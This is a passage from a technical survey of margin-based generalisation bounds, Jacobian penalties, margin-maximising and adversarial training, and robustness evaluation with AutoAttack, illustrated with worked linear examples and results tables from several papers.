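A different approach limits which classifiers a network can represent. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, extend the Rademacher argument for linear classifiers to networks with many layers. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, writes out their result. Apart from constants and logarithms, the test error is at most a ramp loss on the training set, which penalises score gaps below γ, plus

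(B/(γ√m)) × (product of the ‖W_i‖₂) × (sum of the (‖W_i‖₂,₁/‖W_i‖₂)^(2/3))^(3/2)

Here γ is a score gap, B is the length of the longest input, W_i is the weight matrix of layer i, and ‖W_i‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of its rows.

The gap divided by the product of the spectral norms is, up to a factor of √2, the input-margin certificate given by the layer-by-layer bound on the Jacobian. The formula is therefore the bound for linear classifiers with this certificate in place of the margin, multiplied by a factor for the layers that equals 1 for a single linear score. The bound depends on 1/γ, as in the linear case, rather than on γ^(−k/2).

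The product of norms cancels the effect of rescaling the scores. In a five-layer ReLU network with no bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies both the score gaps and the product of the norms by 32, so the bound does not change.

In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) obtain bounds of this kind by adding random noise to the weights. The noise must move every score by less than γ/4 with probability at least one half. The complexity term measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from a distribution fixed before training. This term can be smaller when the network tolerates more noise.

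Earlier bounds of this type, including one from 2018, used the same amount of noise for every weight. Yi and colleagues introduce a matrix A, similar to a Jacobian with respect to the weights, such that noise u changes no score by more than ‖Au‖₂. They then use less noise in directions where A is large.

Suppose a network has five square layers of width 784 whose weight matrices preserve all lengths. The inputs have length 1, the score gap is 0.1, and there are 60,000 training points. The table gives the main term of each bound for this network, without constant factors.

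| Bound | Main term |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier with margin 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | 358 |
| 2018 bound, equal noise on all weights | 1,029 |
| Yi and colleagues, general version | 10,020 |
| Yi and colleagues, low-rank version for 10 labels | 40 |

This network is close to ideal for such bounds because the product of its spectral norms is exactly 1, yet all the bounds for deep networks are far above 1. The low-rank version is about 25 times smaller than the 2018 bound, but it assumes that the scores respond to only ten directions in each layer's weights. Yi and colleagues note that only the general version applies when the network's design does not guarantee this structure. For this network, the general version is larger than the 2018 bound.

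### Adding over layers

Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the product of spectral norms can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, avoid this product by redefining the margin.

The all-layer margin is the size of the smallest set of perturbations, applied to the outputs of all the layers at once, that makes the network misclassify a point. This size is the square root of the sum of the squared sizes of the perturbations, each measured relative to the length of the vector entering its layer.

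The all-layer margin changes slowly when the network changes. Suppose we alter one layer so that its output moves by at most η, relative to the size of its input. We can take the perturbations that made the original network misclassify an input, and adjust the one at the altered layer to cancel the alteration. Every later layer then receives what it received before, so the new network makes the same mistake. The all-layer margin therefore changes by at most η, whatever the Lipschitz constants of the other layers, while the scores could change by η multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all the later layers.

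The complexity of the all-layer margin is therefore a sum over layers, whereas the complexity of the score gap can grow exponentially with depth. For a network that classifies its training points correctly, the bound is roughly 1/√n times the sum of the layers' complexities times the root-mean-square of 1/(all-layer margin) over the training set. Points with very small margins dominate the root-mean-square.

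The all-layer margin is hard to compute exactly, so Wei and Ma bound it, roughly by dividing the score gap by the norms of the hidden layers and of the Jacobians between layers, all measured at the training points. This bound uses the trained network's behaviour on real data instead of the worst case for each matrix, which makes it a better candidate explanation than the spectral bound. For a linear classifier it reduces to the ordinary margin, so the problems of the linear case remain.

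### Can any uniform bound work?

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, object to using uniform convergence bounds at all. Such a bound limits the difference between training and population error for every classifier in a set at once. They argue that for some classifiers this limit must be close to 1 even when the set is as small as possible and the test error is almost zero.

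A simplified version of their linear example shows how. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.022 times the label (+1 or −1), and 100,000 noise coordinates. The noise is random, symmetric around zero and has a total length of about 1. There are 1,000 training points, and the weight vector is the sum of each input multiplied by its label, which is the result of one step of gradient descent from zero. Multiplying the score by the correct label gives the following values, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1:

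| Point | From the signal | From the point's own noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New point | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Training point | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Training point with its noise reversed | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The classifier gets only about 3 in 10 million new points wrong, because zero is five standard deviations below 0.5. But it gets almost all of the training points wrong if we reverse the noise in each one.

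The reversed data set is just as likely a sample as the original, so a uniform bound must also hold for the classifier trained on it. That classifier has almost no error on the population but misclassifies almost every point in the original set. Its two error rates differ by nearly 1, so the bound must be at least that large.

The margin bound for linear classifiers is vacuous here too. The weight vector has length 38.7, so a typical training margin γ is 1.5/38.7, or 0.039, and the complexity term 2/(γ√n) is 1.63, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. The classifier still generalises almost perfectly, so large margins are not necessary for generalisation. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) makes the same point about algorithmic robustness, which is sufficient but not necessary for generalisation.

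Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a ReLU network trained to separate two concentric high-dimensional spheres. When they moved each training point onto the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label, the resulting data set looked typical, but the network misclassified it. They also found that as they trained networks on more handwritten digits, the test error fell but the spectral bounds rose, because the weight norms grew faster than the square root of the number of training examples. Multiplying the bounds by a constant would not reverse this trend.

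The argument is limited because it relies on a classifier that does worse on the sample than on the population. It may therefore not apply to a bound that limits only how far the population error exceeds the training error. It does apply to the usual proofs through Rademacher complexity, because they limit the difference in both directions.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in 2020 that uniform convergence can still explain part of the result if the trained classifier is compared with a simpler one that does satisfy a uniform bound. In the example, the simpler classifier uses only the signal coordinate. It makes no errors, and the trained classifier almost always agrees with it on new points. But proving that they agree requires knowing how the noise behaves, which cannot be determined from the training margins. Mouton's 2024 thesis, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural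 networks*, cites recent work with a similar conclusion, that bounds for networks with more parameters than data points cannot be tight without strong assumptions about the data.

Some generalisation bounds for real networks are below 1, which shows that useful bounds are possible. Dziugaite and Roy computed one in 2017 for networks with random weights, and later researchers obtained others by compressing trained networks. These bounds do not rely on input margins.

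### Do margins predict test error?

A margin could still predict generalisation well even if the bounds that contain it are useless. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, tested this on 550 image networks from a public 2020 competition. The networks form eight groups. Those in the same group were trained on the same data set and reached almost the same training loss, but they differ in settings and test accuracy.

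For each network, Mouton and colleagues averaged the margins of up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the ranking of networks by average margin with their ranking by test accuracy. For plain input margins, the average correlation was only 0.24, which means that ranking by margin ordered about 62% of pairs of networks correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was negative in two groups.

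They attribute this to directions in which the data never vary. Suppose x₂ is a border pixel that is black (0) in every image, and a classifier has the score x₁ + 10x₂. At (1, 0) the ℓ2 margin is 1/√101, or about 0.1. Removing the weight on x₂ raises the margin to 1 without changing any prediction on real images. The small margin shows that an attacker could exploit the border pixel, but it has no bearing on test accuracy.

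Constrained margins allow movement only in the directions in which the training data vary most. Mouton and colleagues find these directions by principal component analysis, and keep between 3 and 8 of them, depending on the data set. If the rows of P are those directions, the linearised constrained margin for a rival label j is

(f_y(x) − f_j(x))/‖P(∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x))‖₂

They repeat this estimate in small steps, as in DeepFool, and keep each pixel within the range found in the data. They also test hidden margins, which are distances to the boundary measured at the output of a hidden layer.

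| Data set | Constrained | Plain input | Hidden, first layer | Hidden, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| CINIC-10 (small photographs), with batch normalisation | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
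| Pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered copies of images | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The constrained margins put about 83% of pairs in the right order. Mouton and colleagues developed the method on the first four groups, and it also did well on the others without being tuned on them. The plain margins in the table are linearised, but poor measurement does not seem to explain their failure, because DeepFool, which usually measures the distance more accurately, made the predictions worse.

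A further test supports their explanation. They measured margins in sets of ten directions, starting with those in which the data vary most. As the variation decreased, the margins became less predictive, and on CIFAR-10 the correlation eventually turned negative. The average margin also shrank quickly. The boundaries that make networks vulnerable therefore seem to lie mostly in directions of moderate variation, ranked roughly 100th to 1,000th.

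This fits the covering bound better than plain margins do, because that bound requires the label to stay the same only at possible inputs. A boundary that no real image can reach does not matter. The bound is still numerically useless, since its table gives 27 for 60,000 images even if the data varied in only five directions.

The constrained margin also has limits as a predictor. In one group, networks with two and six convolutional layers followed separate trends, so the same margin corresponded to different test accuracies. On CINIC-10 without batch normalisation, the correlation was 0.23, and using more directions raised it only to 0.4. Mouton's thesis concludes that in many cases a large margin is not associated with low test error. The thesis covers only small images and networks with at most 12 layers, so the results may not hold for large modern networks.

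Predicting test error is also easier than explaining it. Mouton and colleagues mention a study by other researchers, who used a generative network to create an artificial test set. Accuracy on the artificial images predicted real test accuracy very well, but the researchers learned nothing from it about which property of a network makes it generalise.

### A margin for changes in meaning

Restricting the directions of movement amounts to choosing a different measure of distance. Text requires a different measure because no norm on the letters or words captures whether two sentences mean the same thing. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, measure distance with a second language model, called the proxy, and let an attacker paraphrase a sentence as long as the proxy's representation of it moves by at most η.

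They describe small paraphrases by a vector u. The Jacobian J_M relates u to the classifier's internal representation z, and J_P relates it to the proxy's. The classifier's last layer is linear, with weights w and constant b. To first order, the largest change that the attacker can cause in the score is η√(w·Sw), where

S = J_M(J_PᵀJ_P)⁻¹J_Mᵀ

The attackability-adjusted margin subtracts this from the ordinary signed score:

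y(w·z + b) − η√(w·Sw)

This is the robust score of a linear classifier under bounded noise, except that the penalty varies by sentence. Dividing the absolute value of the score by √(w·Sw) gives a linearised margin in units of the proxy's distance.

Their bound on the error under attack has the same form as the earlier ones, the fraction of training points with an adjusted margin of at most ρ plus a complexity term. Apart from constants, the attack adds ηW√(T/n)/ρ to the complexity term, where W is an upper limit on the length of w and T is an upper limit on the trace of S. This addition can be too pessimistic. For Euclidean noise added directly to the d inputs of a linear classifier, T equals d, which makes the addition about √d times as large as the one Awasthi and colleagues found. The bound also treats everything before the last layer as fixed before training, so it cannot explain why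 learning the representation generalises. Because the penalty is linearised, a positive adjusted margin suggests robustness but does not guarantee it.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the geometry on FinBERT, a model that classifies financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. They generated paraphrases of 185 sentences that it classified correctly. They computed simple upper limits on the fraction of sentences whose classification an attacker could change, but did not evaluate the more complex generalisation bound. The limits reached 1 at small values of η and were close to useless over most of its range.

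The linearised margin was better at ranking sentences. A sentence with a label-changing paraphrase within the median distance had a smaller margin than a sentence without one 91% of the time. The margin's rank correlation with the distance to the nearest label-changing paraphrase was 0.58. However, the Jacobians were estimated from the same paraphrases whose effects were then predicted, so this was not a test on new attacks. The linearised margin was also always smaller than the distance at which a paraphrase changed the label. At the largest values of η, it implied that an attacker could flip the labels of about 97% of the sentences, whereas the generated paraphrases flipped about 39%. The difference is partly due to linearisation error and partly because a few dozen paraphrases cannot cover every way of rewriting a sentence.

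## What does training for larger margins or smaller Jacobians achieve?

Adversarial training fits a classifier to the worst perturbed version of each training point instead of the point itself. For a linear classifier with two labels, we can calculate its effect exactly. Methods for enlarging the margins of networks approximate that calculation, and some omit an important part of it.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the weights

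The hinge and logistic losses depend only on the signed score, y·f(x), and never increase as it rises. The worst perturbation of size ε lowers the signed score by ε‖w‖∗, so the largest loss it can cause is

ℓ(y·f(x) − ε‖w‖∗)

We can therefore train on the worst case without running an attack. The signed score is ‖w‖∗ times the signed margin d, so adversarial training minimises ℓ(‖w‖∗(d − ε)), which is the ordinary loss with ε subtracted from every signed margin.

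Weight decay, the most common penalty on weights, adds λ‖w‖₂² to the average loss. Adversarial training also favours small weights, but its penalty is inside the loss and fades once the classifier fits a point well. For small ε, the adversarial penalty adds about ε‖w‖∗/(1 + e^s) to the logistic loss of a point with signed score s. The factor 1/(1 + e^s) falls from 0.5 at s = 0 to 0.007 at s = 5. If every training point has a margin above ε, scaling up the weights brings the adversarial loss as close to zero as we like. Weight decay still penalises large weights, however large the margins are.

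The two penalties can also favour different boundaries. Suppose every input has 101 coordinates. For the label +1, the first coordinate is 1 and the other hundred are 0.1. For the label −1, all the signs are reversed. With weight decay, the best weights are proportional to (1, 0.1, …, 0.1). With exactly these weights, the signed score is 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 and the absolute weights sum to 11, so the ℓ∞ margin is 2/11, or about 0.18. ℓ∞ noise of size 0.2 can therefore change every predicted label.

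Adversarial training at ε = 0.2 gives a different result. With positive weights, the signed score after the worst noise is

0.8w₁ − 0.1(w₂ + … + w₁₀₁)

Training for a larger ℓ∞ margin removes any weight on the hundred weak coordinates, because that weight lowers the margin. The remaining classifier uses only the first coordinate and has an ℓ∞ margin of 1. Removing the weight also halves the ℓ1 margin, from 2 to 1, because an attacker who can change only one coordinate has less score to remove.

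With more than two labels there is no such simple formula, because the worst perturbation for one rival label may not be the worst for another. Subtracting ε‖w_y − w_j‖∗ from the correct label's lead over each rival j still gives an upper bound on the worst-case cross-entropy loss.

### The robust form of the support vector machine

A support vector machine minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), plus a penalty on the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that this is equivalent to training against perturbations. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) writes out the two problems:

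1. Minimise λ‖w‖ plus the sum of the hinge losses.
2. Minimise the largest sum of hinge losses that an attacker can cause with perturbations whose sizes add up to at most λ.

The perturbations are measured in the dual of the norm used for w. The problems match because of a limit on what the attacker can do. For a fixed classifier, moving one point by a distance s raises its hinge loss by at most s‖w‖, so a total budget of λ can raise the sum by at most λ‖w‖. The attacker reaches this limit by using the whole budget on a single point whose signed score is 1 or less, because its hinge loss can then rise by ‖w‖ per unit of distance.

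Such a point has to exist, and it always does if no linear boundary separates the training data, because every classifier then gets at least one point wrong. If a boundary does separate the data, the problems can have different solutions. For example, suppose the data are x = 1 with the label +1 and x = −1 with the label −1, and λ = 0.5. The first problem has the solution w = 1, b = 0. In the second, any w of at least 2 with b = 0 is optimal, because the loss stays at zero even after the worst perturbation.

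The attacker's budget also differs from the one in adversarial training, where every point can move by up to ε. For n points, a shared budget of λ = nε allows all of those perturbations, so the first problem's objective is an upper bound on the sum of the adversarial hinge losses at ε. But the shared budget also lets the attacker move a single point much farther than ε, for example by 10 when n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01.

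Xu, Caramanis and Mannor used the equivalence to prove that the error of support vector machines approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows, and concluded that these machines generalise well because they are robust. This conclusion fits the margin bounds described earlier, in which the training term is an adversarial error.

### The Jacobian penalty and its cost

In a network, the gradient of the score gap takes the place of the weights but varies between inputs. Adversarial training therefore usually runs an attack such as PGD at every training step and trains on the perturbed images. A Jacobian penalty instead adds the size of the derivatives to the loss and requires no attack.

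Sokolić and colleagues penalise the average of ‖J(x)‖_F² over the training images. They use the Frobenius norm instead of the spectral norm because differentiating the spectral norm would require a singular value decomposition for every image. The Frobenius penalty still requires computing a gradient for each score and then differentiating those gradients with respect to the weights. In a small digit classifier, it raised the time per batch from 0.003 to 0.030 seconds.

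For larger networks, a simplified version of the penalty picks one label at random for each image at each layer. It penalises the derivative of that label's score with respect to the layer's input, which it treats as fixed. This raised the training time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by only 58%.

A random projection can also estimate the full Frobenius norm with one gradient. The method gives each label a random sign, adds up the signed scores and takes the gradient of the total. The squared length of this gradient is ‖J‖_F² on average, because the cross terms cancel. For a Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), matching signs give 7² = 49 and opposite signs give 1² = 1, which average to ‖J‖_F² = 25.

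Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, compared penalties on four norms of the Jacobian, all estimated without computing the whole matrix. They propose penalising the length of the longest column, which measures how strongly a single input coordinate can move the scores. In a linear classifier, this length equals the largest Euclidean output distance per unit of ℓ1 noise. (They write the Jacobian with one row per input coordinate, so for them it is the longest row.)

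Their estimator multiplies JᵀJ by a vector of random signs, then multiplies each entry of the result by the matching sign. Averaging the results over several random vectors gives an estimate of the squared length of every column of J. The last step computes the exact length of the column that appears longest. An earlier iterative method can settle on the wrong column. For a 2 by 2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, it returns 1 instead of 2 in about 30% of runs.

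On small photographs from 100 classes, accuracy under a PGD attack was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with the Frobenius penalty and 14.5% with the new penalty. On a second set of photographs, the accuracies were 20.2%, 20.7% and 23.4%. The attack took only two steps, which is too few to measure robustness. As noted earlier, even 10 steps of PGD can miss most of the fragile images.

### Does the penalty improve accuracy on new images?

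Sokolić and colleagues tested the simplified penalty on ImageNet with an 18-layer residual network. They trained it with and without augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the images.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalisation error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 89.8% | 28.3% | 61.5 |
| No augmentation, with penalty | 59.5% | 35.7% | 23.8 |
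| Augmentation | 59.9% | 46.8% | 13.1 |
| Augmentation, with penalty | 59.5% | 47.5% | 12.0 |

Without augmentation, the penalty reduced the generalisation error by 37.7 points, of which 30.3 came from lower training accuracy and 7.4 from higher test accuracy. Augmentation alone helped much more, and adding the penalty to it raised test accuracy by less than one point.

The penalty helps most when data are scarce. It raised a residual network's accuracy from 55.7% to 62.8% when the network was trained on 2,500 small colour photographs, and from 93.3% to 94.3% when it was trained on 50,000 with augmentation. For digits, compared with weight decay, the penalty raised accuracy from 94.0% to 96.0% with 1,000 training images and from 99.10% to 99.35% with 50,000.

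The Jacobian penalty did little to help a network classify images of people it was not trained on. Sokolić and colleagues trained a network to recognise hand gestures from depth images of six people. With 50,000 training images, the penalty raised accuracy from 97.2% to 97.5% on new images of the same people, and from 45.1% to 46.8% on images of four other people. The generalisation bounds do not cover the four other people, because they apply only when training and test points come from the same population.

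### Does the penalty make networks more robust?

Jakubovitz and Giryes trained networks normally and then added the Jacobian penalty in a second phase, which gave slightly better results than using it from the start. They measured robustness by the average length of DeepFool's perturbation, divided by the length of the image.

| Training | Digits: accuracy | Digits: relative distance | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: relative distance |
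|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.207 | 88.8% | 0.012 |
| Adversarial training | 99.0% | 0.224 | 88.9% | 0.012 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.6% | 0.290 | 88.9% | 0.021 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.4% | 0.342 | 89.2% | 0.034 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.0% | 0.363 | 88.5% | 0.060 |

The cross-Lipschitz penalty, proposed by Hein and Andriushchenko, adds up the squared differences between the gradients of every pair of scores. Jakubovitz and Giryes argue that their own penalty takes less computation, because K labels have K(K − 1)/2 pairs but only K gradients. However, if J_k is the gradient of score k, the sum over pairs equals

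K‖J‖_F² − ‖J₁ + … + J_K‖₂²

so the same K gradients are enough for both. The penalties differ only in how they treat changes that move all the scores together, and such changes do not affect the label. The Jacobian penalty's better results are therefore more likely to come from how strongly each penalty was applied than from the choice of norm.

The Jacobian also shrank much more than the margins grew. On the digits, its average Frobenius norm fell by a factor of 4.4, from 0.14 to 0.0315, while the DeepFool distance rose by a factor of only 1.7. At the perturbed images, the norm fell by a factor of 3.4. The mismatch between norm and distance suggests that the score gaps shrank too, so part of the fall in the norm may just be a rescaling of the scores.

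DeepFool uses the gradients that the penalty shrinks. Rescaling does not affect it, but a penalty applied only at the training images can make the network flat there and steep further away. DeepFool may then miss the nearest boundary, so part of the increase in measured distance could come from a less effective attack. The other two attacks in the study also rely on gradients.

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that many defences looked robust because of gradient masking, then failed against stronger attacks. Researchers now usually test with AutoAttack, introduced in 2020. It combines two versions of PGD, the FAB attack and the gradient-free Square attack, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Jakubovitz and Giryes published before AutoAttack existed, and Tsyganov and colleagues did not use it in their comparison.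 The gains from Jacobian penalties are therefore much better established for accuracy on small training sets than for robustness.

### Maximising the margin directly

A Jacobian penalty acts only on the denominator of the linearised margin. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) instead put the whole ratio into the loss. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) gives this loss as max(0, γ − R), where R is the signed linearised margin and γ is the target. Differentiating R exactly with respect to the weights requires second derivatives of the network, which take a lot of computation, so Elsayed's method treats the gradient norm in the denominator as a constant.

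In the linear example, this shortcut is harmless for ℓ2 margins, because the part of the derivative it omits points along w and only rescales the weights. For ℓ∞ margins, the omission can prevent training from improving the margin. If the weights start proportional to (1, 0.1, …, 0.1), the shortcut increases them all in the same proportion, so the margin stays at 0.18. The exact derivative of the margin with respect to weight i is proportional to xᵢ − 0.18, which is negative for the weak coordinates, so exact training removes them.

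Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, trained a digit classifier for larger margins, using the length of DeepFool's perturbation as the margin. Test error fell from 1.79% to 0.90% when they differentiated through all of DeepFool's steps, but only to 1.46% when they treated the gradients in those steps as constants.

They also found that training should concentrate on the smallest margins. Giving every margin equal weight raised the error to 2.26%, because points already far from the boundary influenced training as much as those nearby. Using only the smallest margins in each batch reduced the error to 1.28%, and adding an exponential function that emphasises small margins gave the 0.90%.

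Larger margins did not bring proportionate gains in accuracy. In three networks that classify small colour photographs, the measured margins grew by 43% to 93%, but the test error fell by only 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. The network whose margins grew most had the smallest fall in error. The margins were measured as DeepFool distances, the same quantity that training aimed to increase.

Later methods avoid second derivatives by first finding the nearest boundary point, x̂. If a small change in the weights raises the score gap at x̂ by an amount a, the boundary moves away by a divided by the steepness of the gap there. So

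derivative of the margin = (derivative of the gap at x̂ with respect to the weights)/‖gradient of the gap at x̂‖∗

In the linear example, x̂ is the input with 0.18 subtracted from every coordinate, so this formula gives xᵢ − 0.18 again. Ding and colleagues' 2020 method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, approximates this derivative. Xu, Sun and colleagues derived an exact expression for their 2023 method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART).

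DyART starts with ordinary training, then uses FAB to find x̂ for each correctly classified image. Its loss is exp(−αR)/α when the margin R is below the target and zero otherwise. It avoids a separate search for every rival label by replacing the highest rival score with a smooth approximation. This approximation is never lower than the score it replaces, so the soft boundary is never further from the image than the true one.

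### Simple and complex methods under AutoAttack

Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to Elsayed's method to see which mattered. They trained a 16-layer convolutional network on small colour photographs and attacked it with ℓ∞ noise of up to 8/255. The table gives the version of each method that did best against APGD, an improved form of PGD that is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under APGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
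|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Elsayed's loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| With initial ordinary training | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| With initial training and a strong exponential loss | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| With FAB margins | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| With FAB margins and a soft boundary | 85.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

The network with the highest accuracy against APGD had almost none against AutoAttack, because nearly every image it still classified correctly under APGD was misclassified under one of AutoAttack's other three attacks. This pattern is typical of gradient masking. The constant denominator may be the cause, because it means the network can improve its training objective by scaling up its scores. Large scores saturate the softmax, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which this version of APGD follows, almost vanishes.

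Brooks and colleagues conclude that initial ordinary training and the exponential loss both improve robustness, but the AutoAttack results do not support this. At the settings they used (α = 3 and a target of 16/255), the exponential loss gives small margins little extra weight, because its slope at the target is still 83% of its slope at the boundary. Replacing Elsayed's loss with the exponential loss at the original penalty strength did not improve accuracy under APGD, which went from 27.6% to 26.8%. Accuracy improved only when they made the penalty 40 times stronger, and they did not try Elsayed's loss at that strength.

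DyART lost almost no accuracy between the two attacks, so its robustness is much more credible. Brooks and colleagues attribute this to its more accurate derivative of the margin, which fits the linear example. However, none of their variants combined all of DyART's other parts, so those parts together could also contribute. The settings also mattered, since the DyART network with the highest ordinary accuracy, 84.9%, scored only 0.01% under AutoAttack.

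DyART can do better than 33.2%. Xu, Sun and colleagues used larger networks, averaged the weights over training and added 10 million synthetic images. Their results came close to the best on RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Margin and consistency losses

Training for a larger score gap and more stable scores takes much less computation than searching for boundary points. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, adds two penalties to the cross-entropy loss, one for score gaps below 1 and one for changes in the softmax probabilities when random noise or blur alters the image. Training takes about twice as long as usual.

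On small photographs from 100 classes, this raised a 50-layer residual network's ordinary accuracy from 63.4% to 69.2%, and its accuracy on corrupted images from 20.0% to 24.6%. Part of the gain on corrupted images may come from training on noise and blur, which were also among the test corruptions. In a similar test with ten classes, accuracy rose by 0.8 points on weather effects and 1.3 points on digital distortions, neither of which the network had seen in training.

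The average mismatch between the network's confidence and its accuracy also fell, from 24.6% to 3.1%. But dividing the ordinary network's scores by a single constant after training reduced its mismatch to 3.4% without moving the decision boundary, so better calibration is not evidence of larger input margins.

Khazem supports the method with a certificate equal to the score gap divided by a local Lipschitz constant, and reports that the ratio of gap to sensitivity more than doubled. But the measured sensitivity is an average over random noise, while the certificate depends on sensitivity in the worst direction. For images with 3,072 inputs, the worst direction can be about 55 times as damaging as a typical random one. The paper also gives identical average gaps for two different networks, so at least one pair of figures is probably a mistake. It reports no adversarial attack, so it shows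 robustness only to ordinary corruption.

### The choice of optimiser

The optimiser also affects the outcome of adversarial training. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Muon, a recent optimiser that replaces each update to a weight matrix with a nearby orthogonal matrix. Each replacement has a spectral norm of about 1, so no single step can greatly increase how much a layer stretches its inputs.

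With weight decay λ, this keeps each layer's spectral norm below its starting value or about 1/λ, whichever is larger. In the experiments on small photographs, λ was 0.0005, so the limit is about 2,000 per layer. Multiplying these limits across many layers gives a useless certificate. Yan, Huang and colleagues present the result as a property of the updates, not as a tight guarantee.

Muon was compared with SGD (plain stochastic gradient descent), AdamW (which scales the step for each weight separately) and SAM (which looks for weights where the loss is flat). The table shows accuracy under ℓ∞ noise of up to 8/255 after adversarial training against such noise.

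| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8% | 39.6% | 43.9% | not tested |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% | 46.1% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1% | 42.6% | 46.6% | not tested |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 31.0% | 12.1% | 30.4% | 28.1% |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 34.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% | not tested |

Muon did best on the two wide convolutional networks, and SGD did best on the other three. SGD also led on ImageNet, with 22.2% compared with 19.0% for Muon and 7.6% for AdamW, although Muon may need more tuning at that scale. AdamW came last in four of the five rows and nearly failed on the transformers.

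These figures come from the most robust version of each network saved during training, and training past that point often reduced robustness. With SGD, WideResNet-34-10's accuracy under attack fell from 44.1% to 37.2% by the end of training, while its ordinary accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.5%. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack fell from 22.2% to 8.4%. In these cases, stopping at the right time therefore mattered more than the choice between SGD and Muon.

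The norm used in training mattered most. After training against ℓ∞ noise with Muon, WideResNet-34-10 classified only 4.9% of images correctly under ℓ1 noise of size 12. Training against ℓ1 noise raised this to 53.6%, but accuracy under ℓ∞ noise fell from 46.7% to 24.9%. The linear example shows how this conflict can arise, because removing the weak coordinates raised its ℓ∞ margin but halved its ℓ1 margin. Training against both kinds of noise gave intermediate accuracies of 38.9% under ℓ∞ noise and 45.7% under ℓ1 noise.

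## Does robustness to adversarial noise cost ordinary accuracy?

Networks trained for robustness usually classify fewer ordinary images correctly than networks trained in the standard way. Margin bounds suggest that robust classifiers should also do well on ordinary inputs, because a large margin on the training points limits the test error. The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities.

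The clean error is the fraction of unperturbed points that a classifier gets wrong. Clean error and adversarial error each have a training value, a test value and a gap between the two. Margin bounds limit this gap, but they do not limit how much the training error rises when we require large margins. Fawzi and colleagues mention the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same label, which makes it perfectly robust but inaccurate.

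Adversarial error is never lower than clean error, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. Low adversarial error therefore guarantees low clean error. Robustness and clean accuracy conflict only if the classifier with the lowest adversarial error has a higher clean error than some other classifier.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured all of these quantities on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They used 10 steps of PGD with ℓ∞ noise of 0.031. TRADES is a training method that penalises changes in the output near each training image.

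| Training | Clean test accuracy | Clean gap (points) | Adversarial test accuracy | Adversarial gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 6.2 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 16.3 | 43.5% | 49.9 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 14.5 | 48.6% | 42.7 |

Both robust methods lowered clean accuracy and widened the gap between training and test accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The ordinary network has no gap on attacked images only because it misclassified all of them in both the training and test sets.

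### A task with an unavoidable conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can have both very low clean error and low adversarial error. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Many weak features are normally distributed with variance 1 and a small mean with the same sign as y.

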